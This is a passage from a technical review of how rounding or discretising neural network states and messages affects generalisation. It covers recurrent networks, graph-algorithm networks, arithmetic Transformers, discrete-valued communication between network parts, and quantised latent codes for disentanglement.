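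Some tasks need more than a finite set of states. Checking whether the parentheses in a string balance requires keeping track of how many are still open, and a machine with a fixed number of states can only do this up to a certain depth of nesting. Rounding all of a network's memory would impose the same limit. Wang and Niepert therefore also used an LSTM, a recurrent network with an additional memory called the cell state, and left the cell state continuous.

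Wang and Niepert trained on parentheses nested up to five deep and tested on strings nested 10 to 20 deep and up to 100 symbols long. With the larger of two training sets, an ordinary LSTM misclassified 33.4% of the test strings. Restricting its hidden state to mixtures of five codes reduced this to 25.5%. The error fell to 0.1% only when they also added connections that let the cell state influence what the network stores or forgets. On strings nested 20 deep and up to 1,000 symbols long, this last version had an error of 2.0%, while the other two did no better than guessing. With the smaller training set, its error on those strings rose to 38.0%. The improvement depended on both the codes and the extra connections. The codes left the network little room to count in its hidden state, and the connections made it easier to count in the cell state instead.

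### Graph algorithms with perfect scores

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also separate rounded states from continuous quantities, but much more strictly. Their network imitates textbook algorithms on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. The six tasks include finding shortest paths and breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of their distance from a starting point. Each node and edge holds a state from the algorithm's fixed list, and one shared block learns to update all the states at every step as the algorithm would.

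The training graphs had at most 16 nodes. On test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, the network solved every graph in all six tasks, averaged over five training runs. A single network trained on all six tasks together also scored 100%. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared it with existing networks that do not round. Even in the better of these, small error rates added up quickly. In breadth-first search on 1,600 nodes, it got 98.5% of the nodes right but did not solve a single graph completely. On shortest paths, it solved 89.5% of 16-node graphs and 3.3% of 80-node ones. But continuous networks do not always fail so early. In finding the distance from a node to the one farthest from it, the same network was perfect up to 800 nodes and scored 83% at 1,600.

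As a further precaution besides rounding the states, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used hard attention, in which a node takes the message from its top-scoring neighbour and ignores the rest. Ordinary attention scores each possible source, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and adds up the messages in proportion to those weights. The weights spread out as the number of sources grows. If the right source scores 5 points more than every other, it gets 91% of the weight among 16 sources but only 8% among 1,600. With hard attention, however, a node can no longer average its neighbours' messages in a single step, which some algorithms would require.

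The network also has to handle edge weights, which can be any number, and rounding these to a few codes would destroy the information needed to compare paths. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore process such numbers separately. The network receives only a marker showing which of a node's edges has the smallest or largest number, and uses it to break ties between sources in equally important states. It doesn't have to learn addition, because the states determine only whether a node or edge should keep its number, increase it by one or pass it on, and ordinary arithmetic computes the new numbers. For example, if a node at distance 3 passes its number to an edge of weight 4 and the edge keeps its own, the edge now holds 7, which it can pass to the next node as that node's distance.

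These restrictions make it possible to prove that the trained network is correct instead of relying on test scores. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and there are finitely many of each, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check that the network changes state as the algorithm requires for every combination. They also checked, for every pair of states, that the marker for the best number raises an edge's attention score. The number of cases to check does not grow with the graph, so the network must follow the algorithm on graphs of any size. A continuous network cannot be checked this way because its possible states cannot be listed. The proof applies to a particular trained network, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova do not claim that every training run will produce a correct one.

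They also tested the network without the discretisation. They report in a single sentence, without scores, that it did no better than the existing networks on any task. This is good evidence that their design needs rounding, but without scores we can't tell how much the separate number path and the other changes helped by themselves.

### Arithmetic in rounds

Altabaa and colleagues explain in more detail what each ingredient adds. The network is meant to solve their arithmetic problems in rounds. If a = 20, b = 2, c = 6 and d = 14, the first round fills in these four values. The second can then compute every variable that depends only on them, such as a + b = 22 and b + c = 8. The third can multiply those results to get 176, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 23. The number of rounds therefore depends on the longest chain of dependencies, not on the number of variables.

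In each round, a Transformer block processes the whole problem at once. Altabaa and colleagues run the block more times for problems with longer chains. During training, they also supply the correct values round by round, so the loss in round two covers only the variables that two rounds are enough to compute.

Between rounds, the network picks the top-scoring option for each part of a token's factored code (its type, variable, operation and value) and adds the four embeddings together. A token for the variable x<sub>42</sub> starts with an empty value, which the network might change to 17 once it has computed the variable's value. With 128 variable names and 23 possible values, there are 2,944 pairings of a variable and a value, but the network needs only 151 embeddings to represent them. The larger test problems contain more variables and longer chains than the training problems, but no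 new names, numbers or other symbols.

Altabaa and colleagues introduced the errors mentioned earlier by occasionally replacing some of the computed values with wrong ones between rounds. The equations remain in the input throughout, so the information needed to correct the errors is always available.

They compared six versions on problems of up to 128 variables, four times the training limit:

| Version | What it learned from | Result |
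|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | Final values | Fails beyond small problems, even within the training range |
| Repeated block, fixed number of rounds | Final values | Slightly better |
| Written working | Worked solutions | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, falls quickly after about 40 |
| Repeated block, more rounds for deeper problems | Correct values for each round | Better than written working, declines slowly |
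| The same, with rounding | Correct values for each round | Much better on large problems |
| The same, with rounding and planted errors | Correct values for each round | Nearly perfect at every size |

For each version, Altabaa and colleagues picked the settings with the best average score over all problem sizes, including those larger than any in training. This inflates the scores somewhat, but it doesn't favour any one version. One setting, how the network represented token positions, had a large effect, and the rounded versions did best by far with a method based on relative positions.

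The benefit of planted errors is harder to isolate. They made no significant difference when the network's repeated block had two layers and helped only when it had four, presumably because the network needs extra layers to find and fix old mistakes before doing new work. The best version with planted errors was therefore deeper than the best version without them, and its latent vectors were also longer. Planted errors were also not strictly necessary. When Altabaa and colleagues trained the two-layer version without them from several random starting points, the best network solved 99.98% of the test problems.

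An analysis of this network showed that its first layer copies the names of the variables being added, and its second layer uses those names to find their values elsewhere in the problem. The last part of the block then adds the values modulo 23, using waves that repeat every 23 units so that sums which differ by 23 produce the same result. These calculations are continuous, and the network rounds their result to one of the permitted values only at the end. The search by name works at any distance, which helps explain why the network could still solve longer problems.

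The network made 40 errors on about 23,000 test examples with 128 variables. In 30 of them, it found the right values but added them incorrectly. In nine it read the wrong variable, and in one it failed to copy a value. Without training on planted errors, it never revisited a value it had already computed, so running it for more rounds could not fix these mistakes. More rounds can help the version that had this training.

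### Does rounding explain the results?

Chain-of-thought tests the argument for rounding, because a network that writes out its steps must produce a specific token each time and so also passes its intermediate results through a discrete bottleneck. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, such a network failed on problems with slightly more than 40 variables. Discrete intermediate results are therefore not enough for generalisation to longer problems.

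The failure was also too sudden to come from a steady accumulation of wrong symbols. Suppose a network writing out its working solves 99% of problems with 32 variables. At the same risk of error per variable, it would solve about 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or 96%, of problems with 128. Instead, accuracy collapsed shortly after 40, so the individual steps themselves became less reliable as the problems grew. Some of these networks still copied the equations correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Rounding prevents old errors in the state from growing, but it cannot help if the block works less well on a longer input. Altabaa and colleagues saw one possible cause in the networks trained only on final values, whose attention spread out as the input grew. Hard attention prevents this, and without it the proof by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova would not cover graphs of every size.

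The comparison between continuous and rounded states supports the argument better because both versions had the same repeated block and the same supervision. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the slow decline of the continuous version to noise that builds up over the rounds. This is plausible, especially given the merging clusters that Zeng and colleagues observed, but rounding also discards everything in the latent vector except the four chosen parts. The network therefore cannot carry forward extra information that is useful only on small problems. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova give this as a reason for rounding their own states.

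Rounding also makes it easier to train each step separately. Both groups could use teacher forcing, which starts a training step from the correct state instead of the network's own previous output. This is easier with discrete states because the correct state is a list of known symbols, whereas the exact latent vector for a continuous state is unknown. Some of the advantage of rounding may therefore come from easier training, and the published comparison does not separate this from the removal of noise.

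A codebook is not always necessary. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) describes networks that repeat the same layers and reach near-perfect generalisation on addition, using special embeddings and no codebook between the repeats. Feeding the original input back in at every layer also halved the errors compared with using the embeddings alone. Later layers then receive the original problem as well as a latent vector that may have degraded, although this does not remove drift.

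### Finding the states without help

Both groups that got near-perfect results supplied the symbols and the correct intermediate steps. They also set the number of steps themselves, using the length of the original algorithm in one case and the depth of the problem in the other. The networks had to learn how to carry out each step, but not what to remember, which procedure to follow or when to stop.

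Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on breadth-first search using only the final answers, in which each node points to the neighbour from which the search reached it. They chose this task because it needs few states and few steps. They varied the number of states, the size of the training graphs, the temperature schedule and the length of training, but no network achieved a perfect score, even on the validation graphs.

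Given k states, the best of the failed networks tended to use one for each distance from the starting node, and most of its correct answers were within the first k layers of the search. With enough states, such a network might score perfectly on graphs like those in training, but it would still fail on any graph that extended further. The correct algorithm needs only two node states and two edge states, because a node only has to record whether the search has reached it, not its distance. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore recommend looking for perfect scores with as few states as possible. With so few, a network cannot store a separate answer for each distance, and a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs would imply that it works on graphs of any size.

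The 1993 networks learned their own states from only a label for each string, so supplying the states is not always necessary. But those machines had at most seven states, and each network had to track only one at a time. In breadth-first search, the network must learn a rule that works when every node in the graph applies it at once.

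## A shared codebook between the parts of a network

Anchoring rounds the state that a network carries from one step to the next. In Discrete-Valued Neural Communication (DVNC), Liu and colleagues left that state continuous and rounded only the messages that parts of a network pass to one another. DVNC splits each message into heads, as described earlier, and all heads of all messages share one codebook. Liu and colleagues hoped that sharing a codebook would let the parts work together in arrangements that did not occur in training.

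### Where the rounding happens

Liu and colleagues applied DVNC to three kinds of network. In a graph network, each object in a scene is a node, and a small network computes a message for every pair of nodes. A node adds up the messages it receives and uses the total to update its state. DVNC rounds this total:

change in node i = f(state of i, action on i, q(sum of messages to i))

Here f is a learned function shared by all the nodes, and q stands for rounding each head to its nearest code.

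In a Transformer, the positions exchange information through attention. In the last two layers, DVNC rounds the attention output before the network adds it to the vector at each position. The third kind of network, recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), consists of several small recurrent networks, or modules, that run side by side. Liu and colleagues used six modules, four of which were active at each step. The modules also exchange information through attention, and DVNC rounds what each one receives before adding it to that module's state.

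In all three, a part's own vector never passes through the bottleneck, so errors in that vector can still build up over many steps. The earlier layers of the Transformer also still exchange unrounded messages.

### Why a common vocabulary might help

The motivating comparison is with human language. Two people who have met very different cats can use the same word and understand each other. Liu and colleagues expected a small set of shared messages to be easier for the parts of a network to learn. They also expected that a part could respond correctly to a familiar message in a new situation, which would make it easier to swap one part for another.

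A simplified graph network shows how this could work. Suppose a node needs to know only whether another object blocks its way, and each message is a single number. A blocking object contributes 1, and any other object contributes 0.05 instead of the ideal 0, because training is never exact. With five objects, each node receives four messages, which add up to 1.15 if one object blocks the way and 0.2 if none does. Suppose the codebook contains these two values.

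With only two objects, the totals become 1 and 0.05. These totals did not occur in training, but rounding changes them to the codes 1.15 and 0.2, so the node responds as it did in training. This works only while each total is closer to the right code than to the other one. The midpoint between the codes is 0.675, so rounding fails with fifteen objects, where fourteen harmless messages would add up to 0.7 and round to the code for a blocked path.

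If objects can block a node from four directions, a network could use one head for each direction, and all four heads could use the same two codes. Sharing a codebook between heads makes sense in this case, although the training loss doesn't require each head to handle a single direction.

The comparison with language fits some of these networks better than others. The nodes in a graph network share learned functions, and the positions in a Transformer layer share weights, so they already encode messages in a common way. The modules in RIMs have their own weights, so they need a shared vocabulary more. However, Liu and colleagues did not exchange modules between networks or add new ones after training. *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents* (2023) comes closer to this, with ten separately trained agents that communicate through a codebook. Their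 communication loss tended to fall as the codebook grew, so a smaller vocabulary was not easier for them to use.

### A bound for one rounded vector

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for rounding. Their two main theorems limit how far a network's results on a sample of messages can differ from its results on all messages of the same kind.

Let φ be a number that the rest of the network produces from a message, such as its loss. With L codes and G heads, there are L<sup>G</sup> possible rounded vectors, called Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub> and so on. Let p<sub>k</sub> be the probability that a message rounds to Q<sub>k</sub>, and s<sub>k</sub> the share of messages in a sample of n that do. If φ never exceeds α in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every k:

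|φ(Q<sub>k</sub>)p<sub>k</sub> − φ(Q<sub>k</sub>)s<sub>k</sub>| ≤ α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The left side is the difference between Q<sub>k</sub>'s contributions to the true average of φ and to the sample average. All messages that round to Q<sub>k</sub> give the same φ, so the contributions can differ only in how often Q<sub>k</sub> occurs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its frequency in a random sample is likely to be from its true probability. Extending this limit to all L<sup>G</sup> rounded vectors at once adds the logarithm of their number, G ln L.

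Without rounding, the same message hardly ever occurs twice. The second theorem therefore covers the space of possible messages with small balls and considers one ball at a time. For messages of m numbers, this can take (4√(nm))<sup>m</sup> balls, so the bound becomes:

α √((m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) + ςR/√n

R is the maximum message length. The factor ς is larger when φ changes sharply within the ball and when more of the sample falls inside it. Rounding removes the extra term because φ has the same value for all messages that round to the same vector. Liu and colleagues describe this as robustness to noise, and they also tested it with an attention layer trained to pick out a fixed vector. Rounding the layer's output made it more robust to a new kind of random distracting vector.

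The paper's example of a discrete message is the sentence "John owns a car", with 15 heads and 30 codes. The sentence has 15 characters including spaces, so the codes presumably correspond to a rough alphabet. The term G ln L is 15 × ln 30, or about 51. The paper compares this with a continuous message of about 100,000 numbers, for which the corresponding term is about 1.2 million with a sample of 10,000 messages. For that sample and a δ of 0.05, the discrete bound is 0.052α. The continuous bound is at least 7.7α, which is useless because the difference can never exceed 2α.

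This comparison exaggerates the advantage. The graph networks in Liu and colleagues' experiments used vectors of 512 numbers, for which the continuous term would be about 4,700. That is still far more than 51, but a loose upper bound does not imply a large error. Liu and colleagues note that a tighter bound is possible if the continuous vectors occupy only a small part of the available space.

### New combinations and the whole model

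The theorem for rounded vectors does not show that a network will handle new combinations. It assumes that the training sample and the test messages come independently from the same distribution, whereas a test of compositional generalisation deliberately changes the distribution. Suppose that the large blue circle has its own rounded vector and never appears in training. The theorem then implies that large blue circles can add little to the average loss on data from the same distribution, but this may be only because they are rare. The theorem does not limit the loss when one does appear, and it does not apply to a test made up entirely of large blue circles.

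The theorem also applies to each rounded vector separately. With 15 heads and 30 codes, there are 30<sup>15</sup>, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, possible rounded vectors. A difference of 0.052α would be small for the whole network, but the theorem allows a difference that large for each rounded vector. The theorem also assumes the codebook is fixed before the sample is drawn, although in practice training adjusts both the codebook and the encoder on the same data.

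Liu and colleagues address these last two problems in an appendix, with a bound on the average loss of the whole model. In a simplified setting with two possible labels, the difference between the average loss on the training examples and the true average is at most

C √((4L<sup>G</sup> ln 2 + 2 ln(N/δ)) / n)

plus a term that shrinks as n grows. C is the largest possible loss. N measures how many settings the codebook and encoder can take, up to small differences. The important change is that L<sup>G</sup> now appears in place of its logarithm, because the proof adds up the errors in the frequencies of all the rounded vectors. In the example with 15 heads, it would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> training examples to bring even the first part of the bound below C.

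According to the appendix, rounding replaces a term that grows exponentially with the length of the vector by one that grows linearly. This is correct, but the bound still grows exponentially with the number of heads. Eight heads with 16 codes each already give 4.3 billion rounded vectors. A single head with 512 codes would make the L<sup>G</sup> term manageable, but it would need a separate code for every combination. The bound is therefore weakest for the factored codes that might help with recombination.

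*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) offers a partial remedy for bounds of this type by counting only the cells that contain training examples, instead of all possible cells. A training set of 10,000 messages can occupy at most 10,000 of the 10<sup>22</sup> possible cells, and perhaps far fewer. But a held-out combination with its own rounded vector falls in a cell with no training examples, so the improvement does not help there. Liu and colleagues present the theorems as support for their claim about limited bandwidth and rely on experiments for the claim about generalisation.

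### Fewer objects and longer gaps

The experiments with graph networks and RIMs trained on one kind of input and tested on another:

| Network | Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Predict where pushed objects move on a grid | 5 objects | 3 or 2 objects |
| Graph network | Predict the motion of three interacting balls | Radius 3 | Radius 2 |
| Graph network | Predict movement in Atari games | Play from frame 50 | Play from frame 150, in a different version of the game |
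| RIMs | Add up numbers, then wait through filler symbols | 500 fillers | 1,000 fillers |
| RIMs | Recognise digits read pixel by pixel | 14 × 14 pixels | Other resolutions |

DVNC improved results on all five tasks, although only moderately for the digits. On the grid, each object can move unless another object or the edge blocks its way. Liu and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement with both two and three objects. They did not test more than five because the five-by-five grid would have been too crowded. The tests therefore involved fewer interactions than training did, and the simplified case above suggests why rounding might help with this. More objects would be a harder test of whether the network had learned a reusable rule.

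The graph networks are scored by the share of predictions whose latent vectors are closer to that of the correct observation than to any other. The average score was higher with DVNC in all eight Atari games. It roughly doubled in Pong, from 0.144 to 0.297, but rose only from 0.868 to 0.879 in Double Dunk. The paper's text describes the improvements as statistically significant in six games and marginally significant in the other two, but only five p-values in its table are below the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect.) Ms. Pac-Man (0.052) and Berzerk (0.066) are slightly above the threshold, and Boxing (0.69) is far above it. If the threshold is divided by eight, the simplest correction for running eight tests, only Alien, Bank Heist and Pong remain significant.

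The changes in ball size, image resolution and starting frame test whether a network can handle unfamiliar inputs, but they do not recombine known attributes. The longer wait in the adding task is closer to a test of drift, because the modules must preserve a total for twice as many steps as in training. DVNC may reduce the noise that the modules pass to one another during the wait, although it does not round the total itself.

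The researchers also validated their networks on shifted data, such as scenes with four objects, which they kept out of the final test. This could favour a method with more settings to choose from. It probably does not explain the whole improvement, because DVNC beat the unrounded baseline across a wide range of codebook sizes and numbers of heads.

### Questions about several objects

The Transformer experiment used Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple coloured shapes with questions about them. Some questions concern a single object, while binary and ternary questions require the network to relate two or three. The unrounded Transformer and three versions with DVNC scored as follows:

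| Network | Ternary | Binary | One object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 57.25% | 76.00% | 97.75% |
| DVNC, 1 head | 58.50% | 80.50% | 98.50% |
| DVNC, 8 heads | 62.67% | 88.00% | 98.75% |
| DVNC, 16 heads | 61.33% | 84.00% | 98.00% |

The gain is largest where information must pass between objects, as Liu and colleagues predicted, although the questions about one object left little room for improvement. Eight heads did best. A single head gained 4.5 points on binary questions, but this may be due to chance because the standard deviation between runs was 7.5 points.

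These results provide little evidence about compositional generalisation, because the test questions have the same form as the training questions. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, point out that the questions are fixed codes that do not combine, and that the standard test holds out no new combinations. Their Transformer, which had no codebook, scored 98.3% on binary questions and 82.9% on ternary ones, well above the best DVNC scores. The two experiments may differ in their data and training, so the scores are not directly comparable. But an ordinary Transformer can do much better than the baseline that DVNC improved on, and rounding may have compensated for some weakness in how that baseline was trained.

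### What the ablations tested

Liu and colleagues also rounded other parts of their networks to test whether the benefit depended on rounding the messages. In RIMs, they rounded either the inputs or the updates to each module's state. Both changes improved on the baseline in the adding task, but by much less than rounding the messages did. So some of the benefit comes from rounding in general, but more comes from rounding what passes between modules.

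In graph networks, rounding the individual messages before adding them up worked significantly worse than rounding the total, and its results varied greatly between runs. The simplified case suggests a reason. If the code for a harmless message were 0.05 instead of 0, the total would still change with the number of objects, and nothing would round it back to a familiar value. Rounding the total ensures that every node receives a vector made of known codes.

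This result does not fit the comparison to language well, because in a language each speaker uses words from a shared vocabulary. In the better version of DVNC, the individual messages are continuous and only their combined effect is discrete. The benefit may come less from a common language than from keeping each part's input close to what it received in training.

Another ablation replaced the nearest-code method with Gumbel-softmax, which did worse on the adding task. None of the ablations gave each component its own codebook, so the experiments cannot show that sharing the codebook matters. An equally narrow continuous bottleneck would have been another useful control, since it could separate the effect of discrete messages from the effect of passing less information.

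Liu and colleagues name two main limits of DVNC. It can help only if communication between the parts matters for the task, and the case for it is weaker if the parts have not specialised. Rounding can also prevent the network from representing some functions it needs. They suggest checking the training loss to see whether the codebook is too restrictive, and using more heads or codes if it is. To suit the method, they also chose shifted tasks where communication was important, its content could be described in discrete terms, and the messages would change in the test.

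### Later tests

The nearest thing to a replication comes largely from the same group. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization for Heterogeneous Representational Coarseness* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2023) compared a method that adapts codebook size with both DVNC and unrounded messages, using graph networks on seven of the same Atari games and a task with moving shapes. On test data like the training data, DVNC did better than unrounded messages on five of the eight tasks and worse on Bank Heist, Ms. Pac-Man and the shapes task.

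They then tested the networks on new pictures cropped in ten ways not used in training. DVNC now had the higher average on all eight tasks. The reported error ranges overlap on the seven games, so most of the individual differences are weak evidence, but if rounding made no difference, DVNC would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on eight independent tasks. The difference is clearest for the moving shapes, where the two methods were almost level on familiar data (0.674 without rounding and 0.672 with DVNC) but scored 0.410 and 0.559 on the cropped pictures. These results support the idea that rounding protects a network from disturbances in its input, but cropping does not test whether the network can recombine objects or attributes.

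SQOOP, another set of pictures and questions, does test recombination. Each question asks whether one of four spatial relations holds between two of 36 objects. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first-named object with only one other object, and the test uses the remaining pairings. Willems and colleagues used it to compare several ways of passing information between the parts of a network, but not DVNC. Every network was almost perfect on the familiar pairings, but the best scored only 72.9% on the new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

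That network, SyncNet, has separate modules that communicate through a single continuous channel. Each module has an internal direction that changes over time, and modules whose directions align exchange more information. SyncNet scored 5.1 points more than the next best network on the new pairings. But it scored 78.9% on the ternary questions of Sort-of-CLEVR, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary Transformer, and Willems and colleagues attribute this gap to SyncNet's narrow channel. Restricting communication can therefore help with new pairings but make it harder to combine information from several objects.

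The modules in these experiments were not interchangeable, even though they had communicated through a shared channel throughout training. Changing which module handled which region of the picture after training reduced accuracy on new SQOOP pairings to chance. Replacing the directions with a method based on the modules' contents made little difference if the network was retrained, with scores between 70.2% and 72.5%. Giving all the modules the same weights reduced the score to 67.0%, although this also made the network smaller. Having separate modules seems to have mattered more here than how messages were addressed.

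## Separate codes for separate attributes of an image

DVNC splits messages into heads but does not specify what each head represents. A factored code needs one head for each attribute, and several groups have trained networks to divide images this way without specifying which attributes exist. Some of these studies measure disentanglement, the degree to which separate parts of a latent vector represent separate attributes. Others measure performance on held-out combinations of attributes, which can be poor even when disentanglement is high.

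### Why reconstruction is not enough

Suppose a network has to reconstruct pictures of blue and red circles and squares from two symbols, each 0 or 1. In one scheme, the first symbol gives the colour (0 for blue, 1 for red) and the second gives the shape (0 for circle, 1 for square). In another, a blue circle is 00, a blue square is 01, a red square is 10 and a red circle is 11, so the meaning of the second symbol depends on the first. A decoder can learn to reconstruct all four objects perfectly from either scheme, so the reconstruction loss does not favour one over the other.

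The schemes differ when training leaves out the red circle. Under the first scheme, the red circle's code is 10, and the decoder has learned from the other objects that an initial 1 means red and a final 0 means circle. Under the second, the red circle's code is 11. The decoder has seen a final 1 only with a square, so it will probably draw a red square.

Schemes that mix the attributes greatly outnumber those that separate them. Of the 24 ways to assign the four codes to the four objects, only eight keep colour and shape apart. For three attributes with three values each, Ren and colleagues count about 10<sup>3</sup> schemes that separate the attributes and 10<sup>28</sup> that mix them, so a network with a randomly chosen scheme would almost never separate them.

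Separate schemes are much simpler to describe, however. With three attributes of three values each, specifying a separate scheme takes about 10 bits, while specifying an arbitrary one takes about 93. A training method that favours simple mappings could therefore find a separate scheme even though there are so few of them.

### Few values and strong weight decay

Latent quantisation relies on this preference for simplicity. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest mapping from an organised set of codes to pictures will be close to the process that produced the pictures. The short list of values for each dimension organises the codes, and the strong weight decay favours a simple mapping.

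Their main measure of disentanglement is modularity. For each number in the latent vector, they estimate how much it reduces uncertainty about each attribute. They divide the largest of these amounts by their total, average these ratios over the latent numbers, and rescale the average so that 1 means each number carries information about only one attribute and 0 means each is equally informative about all of them. For example, if there are three attributes and a number removes 80% of the uncertainty about colour and 10% each for size and shape, its ratio is 0.8, which rescales to 0.7.

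Hsu and colleagues tested the method on four sets of pictures. The best known, Shapes3D, shows a single object in a simple room and varies six attributes: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and angle. The average modularity scores were as follows:

| Network | Shapes3D | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Best earlier method | 0.61 | 0.59 |
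| VQ-VAE, no weight decay | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| VQ-VAE, weight decay | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Latent quantisation, no weight decay | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Latent quantisation, weight decay | 0.91 | 0.77 |

One network that Hsu and colleagues use as an illustration scored 0.99 on Shapes3D, but the average of 0.91 better represents the method's performance. Latent quantisation and weight decay both contribute to that result. Without weight decay, latent quantisation still beat the earlier methods, but by a much smaller margin. The VQ-VAE also separated attributes fairly well with weight decay, so single-number codes account for only part of the improvement.

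A modular network can still spread one attribute over several numbers. Hsu and colleagues gave each network twice as many latent numbers as there were attributes. On Shapes3D, their method, latent quantisation, scored 0.53 for compactness, which measures whether each attribute is confined to one number, while the best earlier method scored 0.62. Latent quantisation also separated attributes less well on photographs of a real robot arm, where its modularity was 0.62, though this was still higher than the best earlier method's 0.53.

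None of these scores measures compositional generalisation, because Hsu and colleagues trained on each whole dataset, including all 480,000 combinations of attribute values in Shapes3D, and then scored the networks on a sample of the same pictures. They acknowledge that the method may suit these benchmarks unusually well, because the attributes take discrete values and the pictures have almost no noise.

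Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, object to giving every dimension a list of the same length. An object may have only a few possible shapes but many possible orientations, so ten values could be too many for one attribute and too few for the other. Their network has one list for all dimensions and a penalty for statistical dependence between the latent numbers. They report better disentanglement than earlier methods, whereas Hsu and colleagues found a single list slightly worse than separate ones. The two findings are compatible, since the penalty can provide some of the disentanglement that separate lists provided. Baykal and colleagues measured disentanglement and reconstruction, so their results also do not show how the network would handle a new combination.

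### What can be proved

Mathematicians have long known that images alone cannot determine which attributes produced them if the mapping from attributes to images can be any smooth function. Suppose the values of two attributes form a round cloud of points, densest in the middle. Rotating the cloud does not change its shape, so the data cannot identify the original axes, and a network could just as well use two mixtures of the attributes. This happens even when the attributes are statistically independent.

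Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* that a network can recover a coarse version of the attributes if their distribution contains suitable landmarks. There would be such a landmark if objects just over 10 cm wide were suddenly much rarer than objects just under 10 cm, whatever their colour. Turning size and colour into pixels may warp and mix them, but a smooth, invertible mapping cannot remove the sudden change in frequency or create a new one, so the boundary at 10 cm survives in the distribution of pictures.

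The theorem requires at least one such boundary for each attribute, and the boundaries must form a grid. The attribute values must also occupy one connected region, among other technical conditions. Under these conditions, if a network learns a smooth, invertible mapping from pictures to latent vectors in which the boundaries line up with the axes, each cell of its grid contains exactly the objects from one cell of the original. The network may encode size on the second axis instead of the first, or reverse its order, but it cannot mix size with colour at the level of cells. It recovers whether an object is wider than 10 cm, but not its exact width.

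Unlike many earlier results, this one allows attributes to be correlated, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider important because bananas tend to be yellow and cows tend to stand on grass. But the theorem applies to continuous attributes that the network divides into ranges, and they explicitly exclude attributes that are already discrete, such as the shapes in Shapes3D. It also assumes unlimited data. It does not explain why latent quantisation works, since that method has no term that detects sudden changes in frequency. The theorem constrains the learned mapping only where there are images, so it guarantees nothing for combinations that never occur.

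Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, turned the theorem into a training method called Cliff. It rewards sharp changes in how often each latent number takes different values, and it rewards these changes for staying in the same place whatever the other numbers are. A third term keeps the values from collapsing to a point. On Shapes3D, Cliff scored 80.3 out of 100 for disentanglement, while the two methods it was compared with scored 70.6 and 69.7. These scores cannot be compared with the modularity scores above because they come from a different measure, based on which latent numbers a classifier uses to predict each attribute. Cliff's latent vectors stay continuous throughout, so even a method designed to recover quantised attributes does not need a discrete bottleneck.

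### From separation to new combinations

Disentanglement is a poor substitute for a test on held-out combinations, as results from the β-VAE show. The β-VAE, a standard method for separating attributes, is a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on its latent vectors. Ren and colleagues trained one on pictures, then added a layer to predict a number from its latent vector. It did worse than an ordinary network on new combinations, even though changing a single number in the latent vector seemed to change a recognisable attribute in the picture.

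Their own method did much better. It combines simplicial embeddings with iterated learning, the retraining over several generations described earlier. In the main experiment, the network has to predict a weighted sum of four attributes in Shapes3D: the three colours and the object's size. These have 8,000 combinations, and no combination in the test set appears at any stage of training. Ren and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the robot-arm photographs and on dSprites, a set of flat white shapes. With half of the combinations held out, the average test errors, multiplied by 1,000, were:

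| Dataset | Ordinary network | Iterated learning only | Simplicial embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 7.9 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Robot arm | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 40.3 |
| dSprites | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 2.5 |

Combining iterated learning with the embeddings gives the best results on all three datasets, but each method's contribution varies by dataset. On dSprites, iterated learning accounts for most of the improvement, and the embeddings alone give almost none. On Shapes3D, the embeddings alone may help a little, although results varied widely between the four runs. Ren and colleagues conclude that each method depends on the other. The Shapes3D and robot-arm results support this conclusion better than the dSprites results do.

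The advantage on Shapes3D remained large when the network trained on only 10% of the combinations, with an error of 17.5 compared with 57.9 for an ordinary network. At 2%, or 160 combinations, the errors were 221 and 356, but the results varied too much between runs to separate the two clearly. The task may favour separate codes because the answer is a sum of contributions from each attribute, but a simple task that multiplied two of the attributes gave similar trends.

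Ren and colleagues think the method works because consistent codes are easier to imitate. The old network samples each symbol from its predicted probabilities. If it has learned that one symbol means blue in every shape, it will usually give that symbol a high probability, so the new network sees the same label each time. If a symbol stands for a mixture of attributes, the label tends to change from one pass through the data to the next, which makes it harder for the new network to memorise. If the old network has rarely seen a blue apple, its labels for one will also vary. But when it draws the usual symbol for blue, that label agrees with what the new network has learned from blue circles and squares, so the new network is more likely to retain it.

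Two observations support this account. The new network learned confident labels faster than uncertain ones, and the test error was much higher when Ren and colleagues always used the old network's top-scoring symbol, which hides that network's uncertainty. Low test error therefore depends on drawing the symbols at random as well as on using discrete symbols.

They also measured whether pictures that differ in more attributes have codes that differ in more symbols. This correlation stopped rising and then slowly fell when the network had simplicial embeddings but no iterated learning, and it kept rising when the network had both. In this case, the network with the better-organised code also did better on new combinations, but the correlation measures the whole code and does not show that each group represents one attribute.

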